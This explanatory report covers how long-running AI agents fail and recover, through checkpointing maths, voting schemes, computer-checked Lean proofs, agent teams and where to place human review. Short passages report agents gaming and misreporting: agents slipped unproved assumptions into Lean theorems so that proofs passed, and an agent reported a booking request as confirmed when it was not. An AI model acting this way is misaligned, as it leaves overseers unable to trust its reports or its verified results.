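*Heddle* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how much longer runs vary in duration. The researchers recorded agents solving programming problems during reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the results. The slowest run took more than four times as long as the median. The training system had to wait for every run in a batch, so many of its processors sat idle until the last runs finished.

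These figures may not match everyday use, because training deliberately encourages varied attempts and some slow runs had to wait for busy processors or share them. But run lengths also differed greatly between attempts at the same problem, so the problem's difficulty can't be the only cause of the variation. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two agents that write similar code at first, but one passes its test immediately while the other fails and needs several rounds of repairs.

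That makes it hard to plan a schedule in advance. *SquidAgent* (2026), which decides when agents should work in parallel, also found that clock time predictions made at the planning stage were unreliable. Zhang and colleagues instead updated their predictions after every step, and these became more accurate as a run went on. A scaffold could use such updates to give a branch more computing power once it seems likely to finish last.

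## How much time do retries cost, and what does saving progress buy?

If the agent or its scaffold notices that a run has failed, it can start again, so the failure delays the task instead of ending it. Retries can raise the chance of eventual success close to 100%, but on a long task they can take many times as long as the work itself.

### Restarting from the beginning

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate of λ per hour of its own running time, and a task takes T hours if nothing goes wrong. A run succeeds with probability e^(−λT), so the agent needs e^(λT) runs on average. If it learns of a failure only at the end, every run takes the full T hours. The expected completion time, which *Energy-aware checkpointing of divisible tasks with soft or hard deadlines* (2013) derives for computer jobs, is:

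T × e^(λT)

An agent that notices each failure at once wastes less time, because it abandons bad runs early. It fails e^(λT) − 1 times on average before it succeeds. Since it fails λ times per hour of work, we divide the number of failures by λ to get the expected completion time:

(e^(λT) − 1) / λ

*On Completion Times under Memoryless Catastrophe* (2026) analyses the same problem in steps. In its model, if each step has a 1% chance of destroying all progress, a 100-step task takes 173 steps on average and a 500-step task takes about 15,000.

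Now suppose the agent saves its progress after each half-life of work, so that it loses only the current part when it fails. The table gives all times in half-lives and ignores the time spent saving and checking.

| Task length | Restart, failures noticed at once | Restart, failures noticed at the end | Saved states, failures noticed at once | Saved states, failures noticed at the end of each part |
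|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 8 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 4 | 21.6 | 64 | 5.8 | 8 |
| 8 | 368 | 2,048 | 11.5 | 16 |

Expected time grows exponentially with task length if the agent restarts from the beginning after each failure. It grows only in proportion to task length if the agent saves its progress every half-life, because it never has to get through more than one half-life without failing. For an agent with a half-life of two hours of running time, an eight-hour task is four half-lives long. With restarts from the beginning, the task takes 43 hours on average if the agent notices failures at once and 128 hours if it notices them at the end. Saving after each quarter of the task cuts these times to about 12 and 16 hours.

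Real agents often seem closer to the slower case. In tests of a small coding agent, *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) found that 93% of unsuccessful runs ended with the agent submitting a patch that failed the tests, while only 0.4% ran out of time. The length of a failed run also depends on the model. On the scientific programming tasks in *ScienceIDE* (2026), unsuccessful runs averaged 7.7 minutes for Haiku and 48.5 minutes for Qwen, which often used all its allotted time.

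### Retries in a network

One attempt at the six-subtask project takes 8.75 hours on average and succeeds 73.5% of the time. If the agent checks only the finished program and starts over whenever it is wrong, the project takes 8.75/0.735 = 11.9 hours on average. If the agent checks each subtask as it finishes and redoes only the ones that failed, the average is about 9.5 hours.

About 15 minutes of that is extra merge bias, because a module that has to be rebuilt takes twice as long.

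PERT can't represent this rework, because its networks have no loops. In 1966, Alan Pritsker and W. W. Happ introduced the Graphical Evaluation and Review Technique (GERT), which allows them. Each arrow in a GERT network has a probability as well as a duration, and may lead back to an earlier point. For example, an arrow could lead from testing back to integration with a probability of 5%. Planners usually have to simulate such networks, and they have used GERT much less than PERT.

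### How often to save

Saving more often reduces the work lost in a failure, but each save takes time. Supercomputer operators have faced this trade-off for decades because a large machine has so many parts that one may fail every few hours. J. W. Young published the standard answer in 1974.

Let C be the time it takes to save, M the average time between failures (1/λ, or 1.44 half-lives), and W the amount of work between saves. Each hour of work then costs C/W hours of saving. Failures strike halfway through an interval on average, so each one destroys about W/2 hours of work, which adds W/(2M) per hour. The total is:

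C/W + W/(2M)

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives Young's formula:

W = √(2CM)

Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, in *A survey on checkpointing strategies* (2024), adapt the argument to silent errors. They assume that a reliable check runs just before each save. An error stays hidden until that check, so the agent loses the whole interval instead of half of it. If C now includes the time for the check, the cost is C/W + W/M, and the best interval is shorter:

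W = √(CM)

Take a saving cost of 15 minutes (C = 0.25 hours) and a failure every 10 hours on average (M = 10).

| | Best interval | Extra time per hour of work | Average time for a 40-hour task | The same task with restarts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures noticed at once | 2.2 hours | 22% | about 50 hours | 536 hours |
| Silent errors, found by a check | 1.6 hours | 32% | about 56 hours | 2,184 hours |

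The percentages come from the simple formulas above, which hold only when C and W are much smaller than M. The exact restart formulas give extra times of 26% and 39%, and the 40-hour figures use these exact values.

Nobody knows M precisely for an agent on a new project, but the interval between saves doesn't have to be exact. Saving twice or half as often as the formula recommends increases the extra time by only a quarter, which in the first case means from 22% to 28%.

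Young's formula also assumes a constant hazard rate. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues note that if the rate falls as a job goes on, the intervals should get longer. The same advice makes sense for an agent that faces a mix of easy and hard tasks. Each check it passes is evidence that the current task is easy, so the next interval can be longer.

#### Many parallel branches

Young's formula can give too long an interval between saves when many jobs run in parallel. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues describe 300 parallel jobs of 10 hours each, where each save takes 6 minutes and each job has a 0.5% chance of failing. For a single job, the formula gives an interval of 20 hours, which is longer than the job itself, so saving partway through isn't worthwhile. But there is a 78% chance that at least one of the 300 jobs fails, and the next stage can't start until all of them finish. Without saves partway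 through, the average time for all 300 to finish is more than 14 hours. Adding four saves to each job reduces this to less than 12.75 hours, even though jobs that never fail take slightly longer.

#### When a saved state already contains the error

Without a check before each save, the agent may store its mistake along with its progress. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) studies errors that are detected only after a random delay. If the computer keeps every saved state and can tell when the error happened, the delay doesn't change the best interval between saves, because the time it adds to each error doesn't depend on how often the computer saves.

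But if the computer keeps only the last few states, all of them may be bad by the time the error appears. In one of their examples, a machine runs for ten days, has an error about every nine hours and keeps three saved states. When saving takes 10 minutes, the best interval between saves is about 100 minutes, and the risk of having to start over is about 1 in 2,600. When saving takes only 1 minute, Young's formula shortens the interval to less than 35 minutes. The three states then cover much less time, and the risk rises to 1 in 2.

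An agent that writes code can avoid this problem, since hundreds of old versions of a program take up little storage. Finding out which version is sound takes more time. If a check is much faster than a save, Bautista-Gomez and colleagues recommend extra checks between saves. Adding two reduces the total time when a check takes less than a third as long as a save. Agents often face the opposite case, because copying files takes seconds while a thorough test or a person's review can take far longer. For a 6-second save and a 100-second check, Aupy and colleagues found it was best to check only at every third save and, after a failed check, to work back through the saved states to the last good one.

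### When trying again doesn't help

The restart formulas assume that every run has the same chance of success, whatever happened in earlier runs. That is reasonable when failures come from power cuts, but much less so when an agent repeatedly makes the same bad decision.

In the earlier example, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time on half its tasks and 80% of the time on the other half. If each task has 20 steps, the agent's first run succeeds on 41% of them. Most of the tasks it fails are from the harder half, so a second run succeeds on only 14% of the failed tasks, and a third on only 4% of those still unsolved.

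The average completion time can be infinite. Suppose each task has a constant hazard rate, and the rates vary across tasks in the way that produces METR's logistic curve with β = 1. A task of length T then needs an average of 1/(1 − T/h) runs, where h is the 50% horizon. That average is 2 at half the horizon, 10 at nine-tenths of it, and infinite at the horizon. Half of the tasks at the horizon succeed on the first run and all would succeed eventually, but a few need so many runs that they make the average infinite. *Asymptotic efficiency of restart and checkpointing* (2018) proves a similar result for jobs whose lengths vary at random. This is a reason to set a maximum number of attempts when letting an agent retry.

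Repeated runs of real agents show the same pattern. In *CWE-bench* (2026), agents made four attempts at each of 250 security repairs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on 138 tasks, sometimes on 44 and never on 68, which implies a success rate of at least 60% per attempt. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, it would have completed at least 97% of the tasks within four tries, but it completed only 72.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 gained more from retries because it had mixed results on 66 tasks.

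An agent may still have a small chance of solving some tasks that it fails in every run. The small coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare* failed 76 of 128 tasks in all 16 runs, but the paper points out that a task with a 10% success rate has a 43% chance of going unsolved in eight runs. Whether a task is impossible or just unlikely hardly matters for planning, because even at 10% per run the agent needs ten full runs on average to succeed once.

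#### Repeating the same mistake

Retries work badly when the agent doesn't know why it failed. *LEAF* (2026) had models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 control robots, and told them only whether each attempt had succeeded. In one task, a weighted card tipped off a shelf unless the robot slid it by the right end. In another, an empty carton buckled under the boxes stacked on it. In 25 of 28 retries, the agents repeated the choice that had caused the failure, usually changing only the speed or a small detail of position. Fresh agents that were told the hidden cause succeeded in 75% to 100% of runs, so the robots were physically able to do the tasks.

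An agent that returns to a saved state therefore needs to keep some information about what went wrong. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's context and its environment but keeps a separate memory of earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) has a reviewer model diagnose the failure and choose which saved state to restore. The reviewer's instructions include a warning that a state containing the same obstacle will lead to the same failure, along with the number of times each state has already been tried without success. A short diagnosis may also be safer than the full record of the failed attempt, given the evidence that seeing their own wrong answers can make models less accurate.

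Wang and colleagues estimated that restoring the agent's own state to just before the original fault would have been enough for recovery in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it after being restored. Agents or their scaffolds responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief.

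All of these runs failed, so they can't show how often retries work, and the researchers didn't rerun the agents to test the figure of 35. Still, if more than half of such failures start in the plan, frequent saving will help agents less than it helps supercomputers.

### Durable execution

Agent systems already use saved progress to recover from crashes. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, a November 2026 article by Kiran Prakash of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes the usual method. The software that runs the agent records the result of every step that involves the outside world. After a crash, the program starts again from the beginning, but it reads the recorded results instead of repeating those steps, and so returns to where it stopped.

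Prakash's example is an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, and then waits three weeks for delivery. A server may well restart during those weeks. Without a record of its progress, the agent would have to start over, and it might order the parts twice.

Prakash also warns that a durable record isn't necessarily correct. If the agent misread the quantity on the first day, every restart restores the wrong number. A recorded result can also go out of date, for instance if the supplier raises the price after the agent has placed the order. And an agent may report a step as done when it isn't. In an August 2026 article about its agent benchmark ThinkingBox, Microsoft gives the example of an agent that confirmed a customer's special request while the booking's field for such requests was still empty.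 A system that relied on the agent's report would skip that step after a crash.

A crash can also leave an action unrecorded. If the connection fails after the supplier receives an order but before the agent gets the reply, the system has no record of whether the order went through. Ordinary software can safely resend the request because it attaches a unique key that lets the supplier recognise a duplicate. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model writes its request afresh each time. The second order may differ in wording or even contents, so a key based on the first may not match, and the supplier may fill both.

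## Can more agents, repeated attempts and automatic checks prevent the decline?

Retries help only if the agent or its scaffold can detect an error. If neither can, they can still ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Digital communication relies on similar redundancy. Noise often flips individual bits, but error-correcting codes repair them, so even very long messages arrive intact. If agents could correct their errors at every step with as little extra work, there would be no fixed limit on the length of the tasks they could complete.

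The best demonstration is a system called MAKER, which made more than a million moves in a row in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution rarely got beyond five or six disks.

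MAKER splits the puzzle into single moves and makes several fresh model calls for each one. Each call includes the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. MAKER accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. It also discards responses that are too long or in the wrong format, because these often contain muddled reasoning.

### How voting lowers the error rate

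Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, that the votes are independent, and that there is only one possible wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, with w wrong votes and w + k right ones. Its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. If we swap every vote, we get a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever the value of w. The odds that the right answer wins are therefore (p/(1 − p))^k to 1, which gives:

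P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If there are several possible wrong answers, they split the wrong votes, and the right answer wins more often than this.

The product rule still applies to the whole task, so we raise this probability to the power of the number of steps. The table shows the results for a model that gets each step right 90% of the time.

| Lead required (k) | Average votes per step | Steps at 50% success | Success over a million steps |
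|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single vote) | 1 | 7 | almost 0% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 506 | almost 0% |
| 6 | 7.5 | 368,000 | 15% |
| 7 | 8.8 | 3.3 million | 81% |
| 8 | 10 | 29.8 million | 98% |

For any fixed k, success still declines geometrically as the task gets longer. But raising k by one makes errors about nine times rarer for this model, so it can do a task nine times as long at the same success rate. For a target success rate t over s steps, the required lead is approximately:

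k = ln(s / ln(1/t)) / ln(p/(1 − p))

The lead therefore has to grow only with the logarithm of the task's length. In this model, 95% success requires a lead of 8 votes for a million steps and 11 for a billion. The total number of votes grows slightly faster than the number of steps, whereas the amount of work grows exponentially if the system restarts from the beginning after every failure. The votes on one step can also run at the same time, although the system may have to wait for a slow one.

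Voting works best on very small subtasks. A model that is right 90% of the time on each step gets a 100-step subtask entirely right only 0.003% of the time, so two votes would almost never both be correct. Under Meyerson and colleagues' assumptions, voting on 100-step subtasks would cost about 34,000 times as much per step as voting on single steps.

### The million-step run

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't do extended reasoning before it answers. They estimated its error rate on a random sample of moves, then calculated that a lead of three votes would be enough. At an error rate of one in a thousand, for example, the formula gives a 35% chance of completing the puzzle with a lead of two and a 99.9% chance with a lead of three. In the full run, the vast majority of moves needed only a few votes, but one took 18 rounds.

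A long chain can succeed even when the model makes mistakes, but this result depends on conditions that most long tasks don't meet.

The researchers put the winning strategy in every prompt to test how reliably a model carries out a plan, separately from whether it can think of one. They acknowledge that a short ordinary program could have made the same moves. Most projects differ because nobody can list the steps before the work starts. The researchers have begun to extend the method by having agents also vote on how to divide up a problem, but so far they report only preliminary results on multiplying large numbers.

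MAKER could also count votes by comparing answers exactly, because two correct Hanoi moves are identical. Correct versions of a computer program almost never match character for character, so another model would have to judge whether they do the same thing, and it could make mistakes.

Finally, the moves were about equally hard. The error rate per move stayed nearly the same as the researchers added disks, so they could use a sample of moves to predict how the full run would go. A project whose last stage is much harder than its first would need a larger lead in that stage, or might contain steps for which no lead is large enough.

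### When the votes agree on a wrong answer

The formula's weakest assumption is that votes are independent. Suppose the model misreads one position in a million in the same way every time. On those steps, all the votes agree on the wrong answer, so requiring a larger lead doesn't help. The chance of completing a million steps without an error is then at most 37%.

Voting lowers accuracy on a step that the model usually gets wrong. If each vote is right 40% of the time and all wrong votes go to the same answer, the right answer wins 23% of the time when a lead of three votes is required and 4% when a lead of eight is required. A single step like this would reduce the success rate in the last row of the table from 98% to about 4%.

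Error-free runs are more common when errors on different steps are correlated. But voting on a step relies on the voters making different mistakes, so correlated votes make error-free runs rarer.

Meyerson and colleagues found some correlated errors in their own run by counting the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced one or two such steps at most, but there were many more when the system accepted very long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with around 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding the long answers barely changed the average error rate because they were rare, but it removed many of the steps on which both votes were wrong.

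Pushkin and Abbé tested the same kind of voting on the Checkers Jumping puzzle, but without discarding suspect answers. The table shows GPT-5.2's success rate when each move used separate model calls and an answer needed a three-vote lead to win.

| Pieces on each side | Moves | Without voting | With voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% |
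| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% |

Voting nearly always solved the 288-move puzzle but never solved the 255-move one, so length can't explain this pattern. The results depend on whether a puzzle contains a position that the model consistently gets wrong. With 16 pieces, the errors varied enough for voting to remove them.

The hard positions mostly differed between models. Votes from several models might therefore succeed where many votes from one model fail, although Pushkin and Abbé didn't test this. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question for each vote, which could help if the exact wording causes the mistake. Neither method would help if all the models lack the same knowledge.

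### What an automatic checker adds

If a program can check answers perfectly, the agent doesn't need a vote, and the right answer can be less common than a wrong one as long as it turns up occasionally. If an agent finds a correct proof in 10% of independent attempts, it needs ten attempts on average and has a 99% chance of success within 44. If the other attempts all gave the same wrong answer, a vote that stopped when one answer led by three would choose correctly about 0.1% of the time. Even with a checker, the agent may be unable to solve some problems however often it tries.

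Most checkers are imperfect. Suppose that a checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts a share f of the wrong ones, and that the agent keeps trying until an answer passes. The chance that the accepted answer is correct is:

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.9 and f = 1%, about one accepted answer in 900 is wrong, so a chain of 1,000 such subtasks would have only a 33% chance of being entirely correct. If the checker accepts only one in 10,000 wrong answers, that chance rises to 99%. In a long chain, how often the checker misses errors can matter more than how often the agent is right the first time.

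### Two very long proofs

Mathematicians can get an extremely low rate of missed errors by writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. Two projects in 2026 used it to check far longer proofs than earlier projects had. Both mainly translated human mathematicians' existing proofs into Lean, which requires writing out the steps that a human author would skip.

In August 2026, dozens of agents took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. According to Anthropic, whose Claude model powered the agents, the proof has 13 million lines of Lean code and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each intermediate theorem had independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an undetected error,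 the chance that all were correct would have been less than one in a trillion.

In October, the company Axiom Math completed a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

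#### How the checks stop errors from spreading

The Fermat agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Each theorem links to the theorems it relies on. Agents use this network to choose what to prove next, and many can work on it in parallel.

If an agent writes a faulty proof, Lean rejects it, and the theorem stays unproved until an agent finds a valid one. The mistake delays the work but doesn't make later theorems wrong. This is like checking every subtask before saving it, except that Lean misses almost no errors. The combined success rate for 29,500 theorems can stay high if the rate for each is practically 100%.

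A false statement can still waste much work, because other agents may plan around it before anyone discovers that it can't be proved. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the project, reports that agents usually checked whether a statement was true before trying to prove it, and caught several false ones early. On the third day, for example, one agent pointed out that another's claim about certain functions was wrong, and the second agent agreed and abandoned its planned route.

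Even with the checker, several early attempts at the Fermat proof failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, where the shared network recorded which theorems existed and what each one needed. Anthropic credits the network with reducing the harm from the agents' fading memory of earlier work, but didn't test it separately from the other changes.

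Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe similar problems in long Lean projects, where statements drift from their intended meaning, dependencies become tangled, and a repair in one place breaks work elsewhere. In their system, LeanMarathon, agents review the statements critically before other agents prove them. The system then works upward from the theorems that depend on nothing else, running automatic checks at every round.

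#### What Lean doesn't check

Lean checks whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not whether those assumptions are the ones people wanted. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a Chinese report on the Axiom project, compares the problem to proving that a bridge can carry heavy trucks by first assuming that its piers are strong enough. Early in the project, agents repeatedly added such unproved assumptions to their theorems. Lean accepted the proofs, and Axiom later had to delete tens of thousands of lines that relied on these assumptions.

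The final theorem therefore needs a separate check. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on *Xena*, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, explains that Lean code is an important sign of correctness, but that AI-written code needs some further tests first. For the Fermat proof, Anthropic used a program to confirm that the proof's final statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. These two tests rule out a hidden assumption anywhere in the chain, so people didn't have to read all 29,500 theorems.

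#### What people contributed

People wrote only one line of Lean for the Fermat project, the statement of the theorem. They sometimes commented on priorities or encouraged the agents, but they contributed no mathematics during the run. The agents did have a detailed route to follow, a published exposition of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof. They also built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects. They still had to work out thousands of intermediate statements themselves, so the route was far less complete than the plan in the Hanoi prompts.

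The Axiom project needed more human direction. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors and show the 108-milestone plan they initially gave the agents. According to 机器之心, progress almost stopped on 13 October. Dozens of agents kept writing code but completed only one milestone-level task all day, because the remaining problems contained many smaller, hidden ones. Axiom then divided the work into smaller, clearer tasks and required agents to explain how their proofs would combine into the needed result.

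People also helped when the published plan turned out to be wrong. The agents found a counterexample to a step in John Walter's 1986 argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important tool in the classification. The mistake had gone unnoticed for almost 40 years. The theorem was true but needed a different proof, so Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification. The key idea came from a theory Solomon had proposed in 1976.

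Checking also caused delays. As Axiom's code grew, a change to a basic theorem could force Lean to recheck everything that depended on it, and the checker fell behind the agents. Engineers had to add a shared store of finished checks and run more checks in parallel.

The Fermat agents were poor at predicting how long their work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, a major part of the proof. They finished it that evening. In another case, an agent estimated that a lemma would take days, but a second agent found that it depended on a result already estimated to take months.

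These projects show that agents can complete tasks with tens of thousands of dependent parts when they have an almost perfect checker and a known goal. Few other tasks have both. Software tests check only the behaviour that someone thought to test, and no program can reliably decide whether a business plan is sound. Success in Lean is therefore weak evidence that agents could manage equally long projects in software or business, even if the subtasks were no harder.

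### Do teams do better than single agents?

The proof projects used large teams of agents, but neither reported how well a single agent would have done with the same budget. Google researchers Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, testing 260 combinations of model, task type and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, and gave single agents and teams the same instructions, tools and total budget.

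The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents work separately and the system joins their answers without comparing them. In centralised teams, a lead agent assigns the work and reviews the results. In decentralised teams, the agents discuss their answers with each other. Hybrid teams have a lead agent and some direct discussion between agents.

| Type of task | Single agent's average score | Change with a team, worst to best structure |
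|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the best financial team scored 63.1%. Across all the benchmarks and team structures, the average change was −0.3%.

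Financial analysis was easy to divide among agents. One could study the news, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, before the lead agent combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks were mostly short sequences of steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, although looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

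Equal token budgets make this a fair test of structure, but they also put teams at a disadvantage, because messages between agents use tokens that a single agent could use for reasoning. Centralised teams took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, while both had about 4,800 tokens per attempt. Many customers would pay for more tokens to get a better or faster result. The Fermat project used about six billion output tokens, so it is evidence about a very different situation.

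Teams also rarely helped when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues found this pattern more robust than their other statistical results. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, since a score of 60% can't rise by 81% without exceeding 100%. Teams may become less useful for current tasks as models improve, but better models also let people attempt harder tasks, on which a single agent may again score below 45%.

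The study's models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind the best models of late 2026. Kim and colleagues report that the ranking of team structures stayed consistent on newer models they had not used to fit their predictions. Two 2026 studies of parallel agents also found that coordination and repeated work can cancel out the benefits of a larger team. The 45% threshold is less likely to last than the difference between divisible and sequential tasks.

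#### Do errors multiply by 17?

Kim and colleagues report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures estimate, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures create. They can't be ratios of failure rates, since single agents failed 53.4% of the time and a team couldn't fail even twice as often.

The paper puts the increase in actual failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Its overall averages imply a failure rate of 63.0% for independent teams, or 1.18 times the single-agent rate, and 53.7% for centralised teams, almost the same as for a single agent. The larger measure of error amplification also had no significant independent effect on scores after controlling for factors such as efficiency and communication overhead. The data support the view that some review is better than none, but not that unreviewed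 teams are many times more likely to fail.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 with a theoretical limit based on the product rule. If n agents each do one necessary subtask and fail independently with probability p, the team's failure rate is at most n times p. Three agents that each fail 10% of the time have a team failure rate of 27.1%, which falls to 7.3% if a lead agent catches and corrects three-quarters of the errors.

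The limit can't explain a factor of 17.2, because the teams in Google's main experiments had at most four agents. Its baseline is also misleading for anyone choosing between a team and a single agent, because it compares three agents doing three subtasks with one agent doing one subtask. A single agent doing all three would also fail 27.1% of the time.

Combining different models in a team is one way to reduce shared errors, but early results are inconsistent. In a small test on web research, Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made only of the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. The agents cooperated on a task rather than voting on single steps, so the test doesn't show whether voting among different models would solve the hard positions in Checkers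 Jumping.

### Does each new agent start at a high risk again?

There is also a theoretical argument that dividing a long task among agents always makes it less likely to succeed. It relies on the Weibull curves that Hamilton fitted to METR's data, in which the hazard rate falls as tasks get longer. An agent that has worked for 30 hours supposedly has a low hazard rate, whereas a new agent would start at the high initial rate.

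Under the Weibull curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and k = 0.7 completes a 40-hour task 16% of the time. If four such agents each do 10 hours of the task, each succeeds 50% of the time, so the product rule seems to give an overall success rate of only 6%.

This calculation assumes that the hazard falls because an agent becomes more reliable during a run. But a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. In the earlier example of such a mix, one agent completes 41% of the 20-step tasks. If a new agent takes over after ten steps, it faces the same risk at each step, 1% on an easy task and 20% on a hard one, so the two agents together also complete 41%.

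The argument would predict 26%, because the average success rate on ten steps is 51% and 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26. But multiplying the averages assumes that one half of a task can be easy and the other hard, while in this example both halves are always equally hard. Even if the difficulty did change halfway through, a single agent would face the same change, so replacing it would still make no difference.

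The conclusion doesn't follow even if agents do become more reliable as they work, because dividing the task also makes it possible to check each part. Suppose a checker catches every failure at the end of a run or part, and each new attempt has the same chance of success. A single agent then needs an average of 6.2 attempts to complete the 40-hour task, or 249 hours of work. Four agents with 10-hour parts need an average of two attempts each, or 80 hours in total. That is about a third as much work, despite the higher risk at the start of each part.

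Replacing an agent can hurt performance if the new one doesn't know what the old one learned. An engineer who has spent a week on a program knows which repairs have already failed, and a brief note may leave that out. But a new agent may also benefit from not seeing a long history of mistakes, as some models did in the experiments on adding numbers. We can't determine which effect is larger from METR's success rates, because they come from separate tasks of different lengths. Researchers would have to compare one agent working throughout with a new agent taking over partway, using the same long tasks, checks and total budget.

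## Where should people check an agent's work?

Most projects have no checker as reliable as Lean, so people still have to inspect some of the work. At a human checkpoint, the agent can't continue until a person has inspected its work. Each one takes the reviewer's time and can delay the agent, so it matters where the checkpoints go.

### What a check is worth

Suppose a subtask is wrong with probability e, and a reviewer who looks at it catches the error with probability d. If nobody catches the error there, the agent wastes L hours on later work before it comes to light. The error may also do damage outside the project, at an average cost of H. An agent hour costs a, a reviewer hour costs w, and the review takes r hours. The review is worth its price if:

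e × d × (aL + H) > w × r

In the six-subtask project, each subtask fails 5% of the time. We assume for now that reviewers catch every error in the work they review, and that a final check finds any errors in work they didn't review. A wrong plan found at the end wastes all 16 hours, for an expected loss of 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 hours. If a reviewer finds it right after planning, the expected loss is 0.05 hours. A wrong module found at the end wastes its own 4 hours plus 3 hours of integration and testing, but the other two modules remain usable.

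The last column of the table prices an agent hour at $10 and a reviewer hour at $100. Both prices are invented.

| Subtask | Expected loss if found at the end | Expected loss if found at once | Saving | Review time the saving pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.80 hours | 0.05 hours | 0.75 hours | 4.5 minutes |
| One module | 0.35 hours | 0.20 hours | 0.15 hours | 54 seconds |
| Integrate | 0.15 hours | 0.10 hours | 0.05 hours | 18 seconds |
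| Test | 0.05 hours | 0.05 hours | none | none |

This is why agent hours and reviewer hours need separate prices. At these prices, half an hour of review that saves 0.75 agent hours costs $50 and saves only $7.50, even though it saves more hours than it takes. If the agent is running experiments on rented computers at $500 an hour, the same review saves $375, which is more than it costs. An engineer writes in *judgment is all you need* that coding agents gave the team practically unlimited time at an affordable price, and that the main limit on the team's productivity is now judgement.

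At ordinary prices, then, saving agent time rarely justifies a careful human review, but preventing the damage H often does. Suppose half of all wrong plans would get past the final check and cost the customer $4,000 each. Preventing this damage is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × $4,000 = $100 on average, enough to pay for an hour of review.

Reviewers also reject good work by mistake. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of sound modules and the agent rebuilds them from scratch, the expected waste is 0.95 × 0.10 × 4 = 0.38 hours per module. That is more than twice the 0.15 hours the review saves.

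### Inspection on production lines

Factory managers also have to choose where to check work. *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies* (Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding, 2006) reviews 58 papers on inspection, most of them about where on a production line to do it. A factory spends more on inspection if it checks unfinished parts instead of only finished products, but the items it scraps are less expensive.

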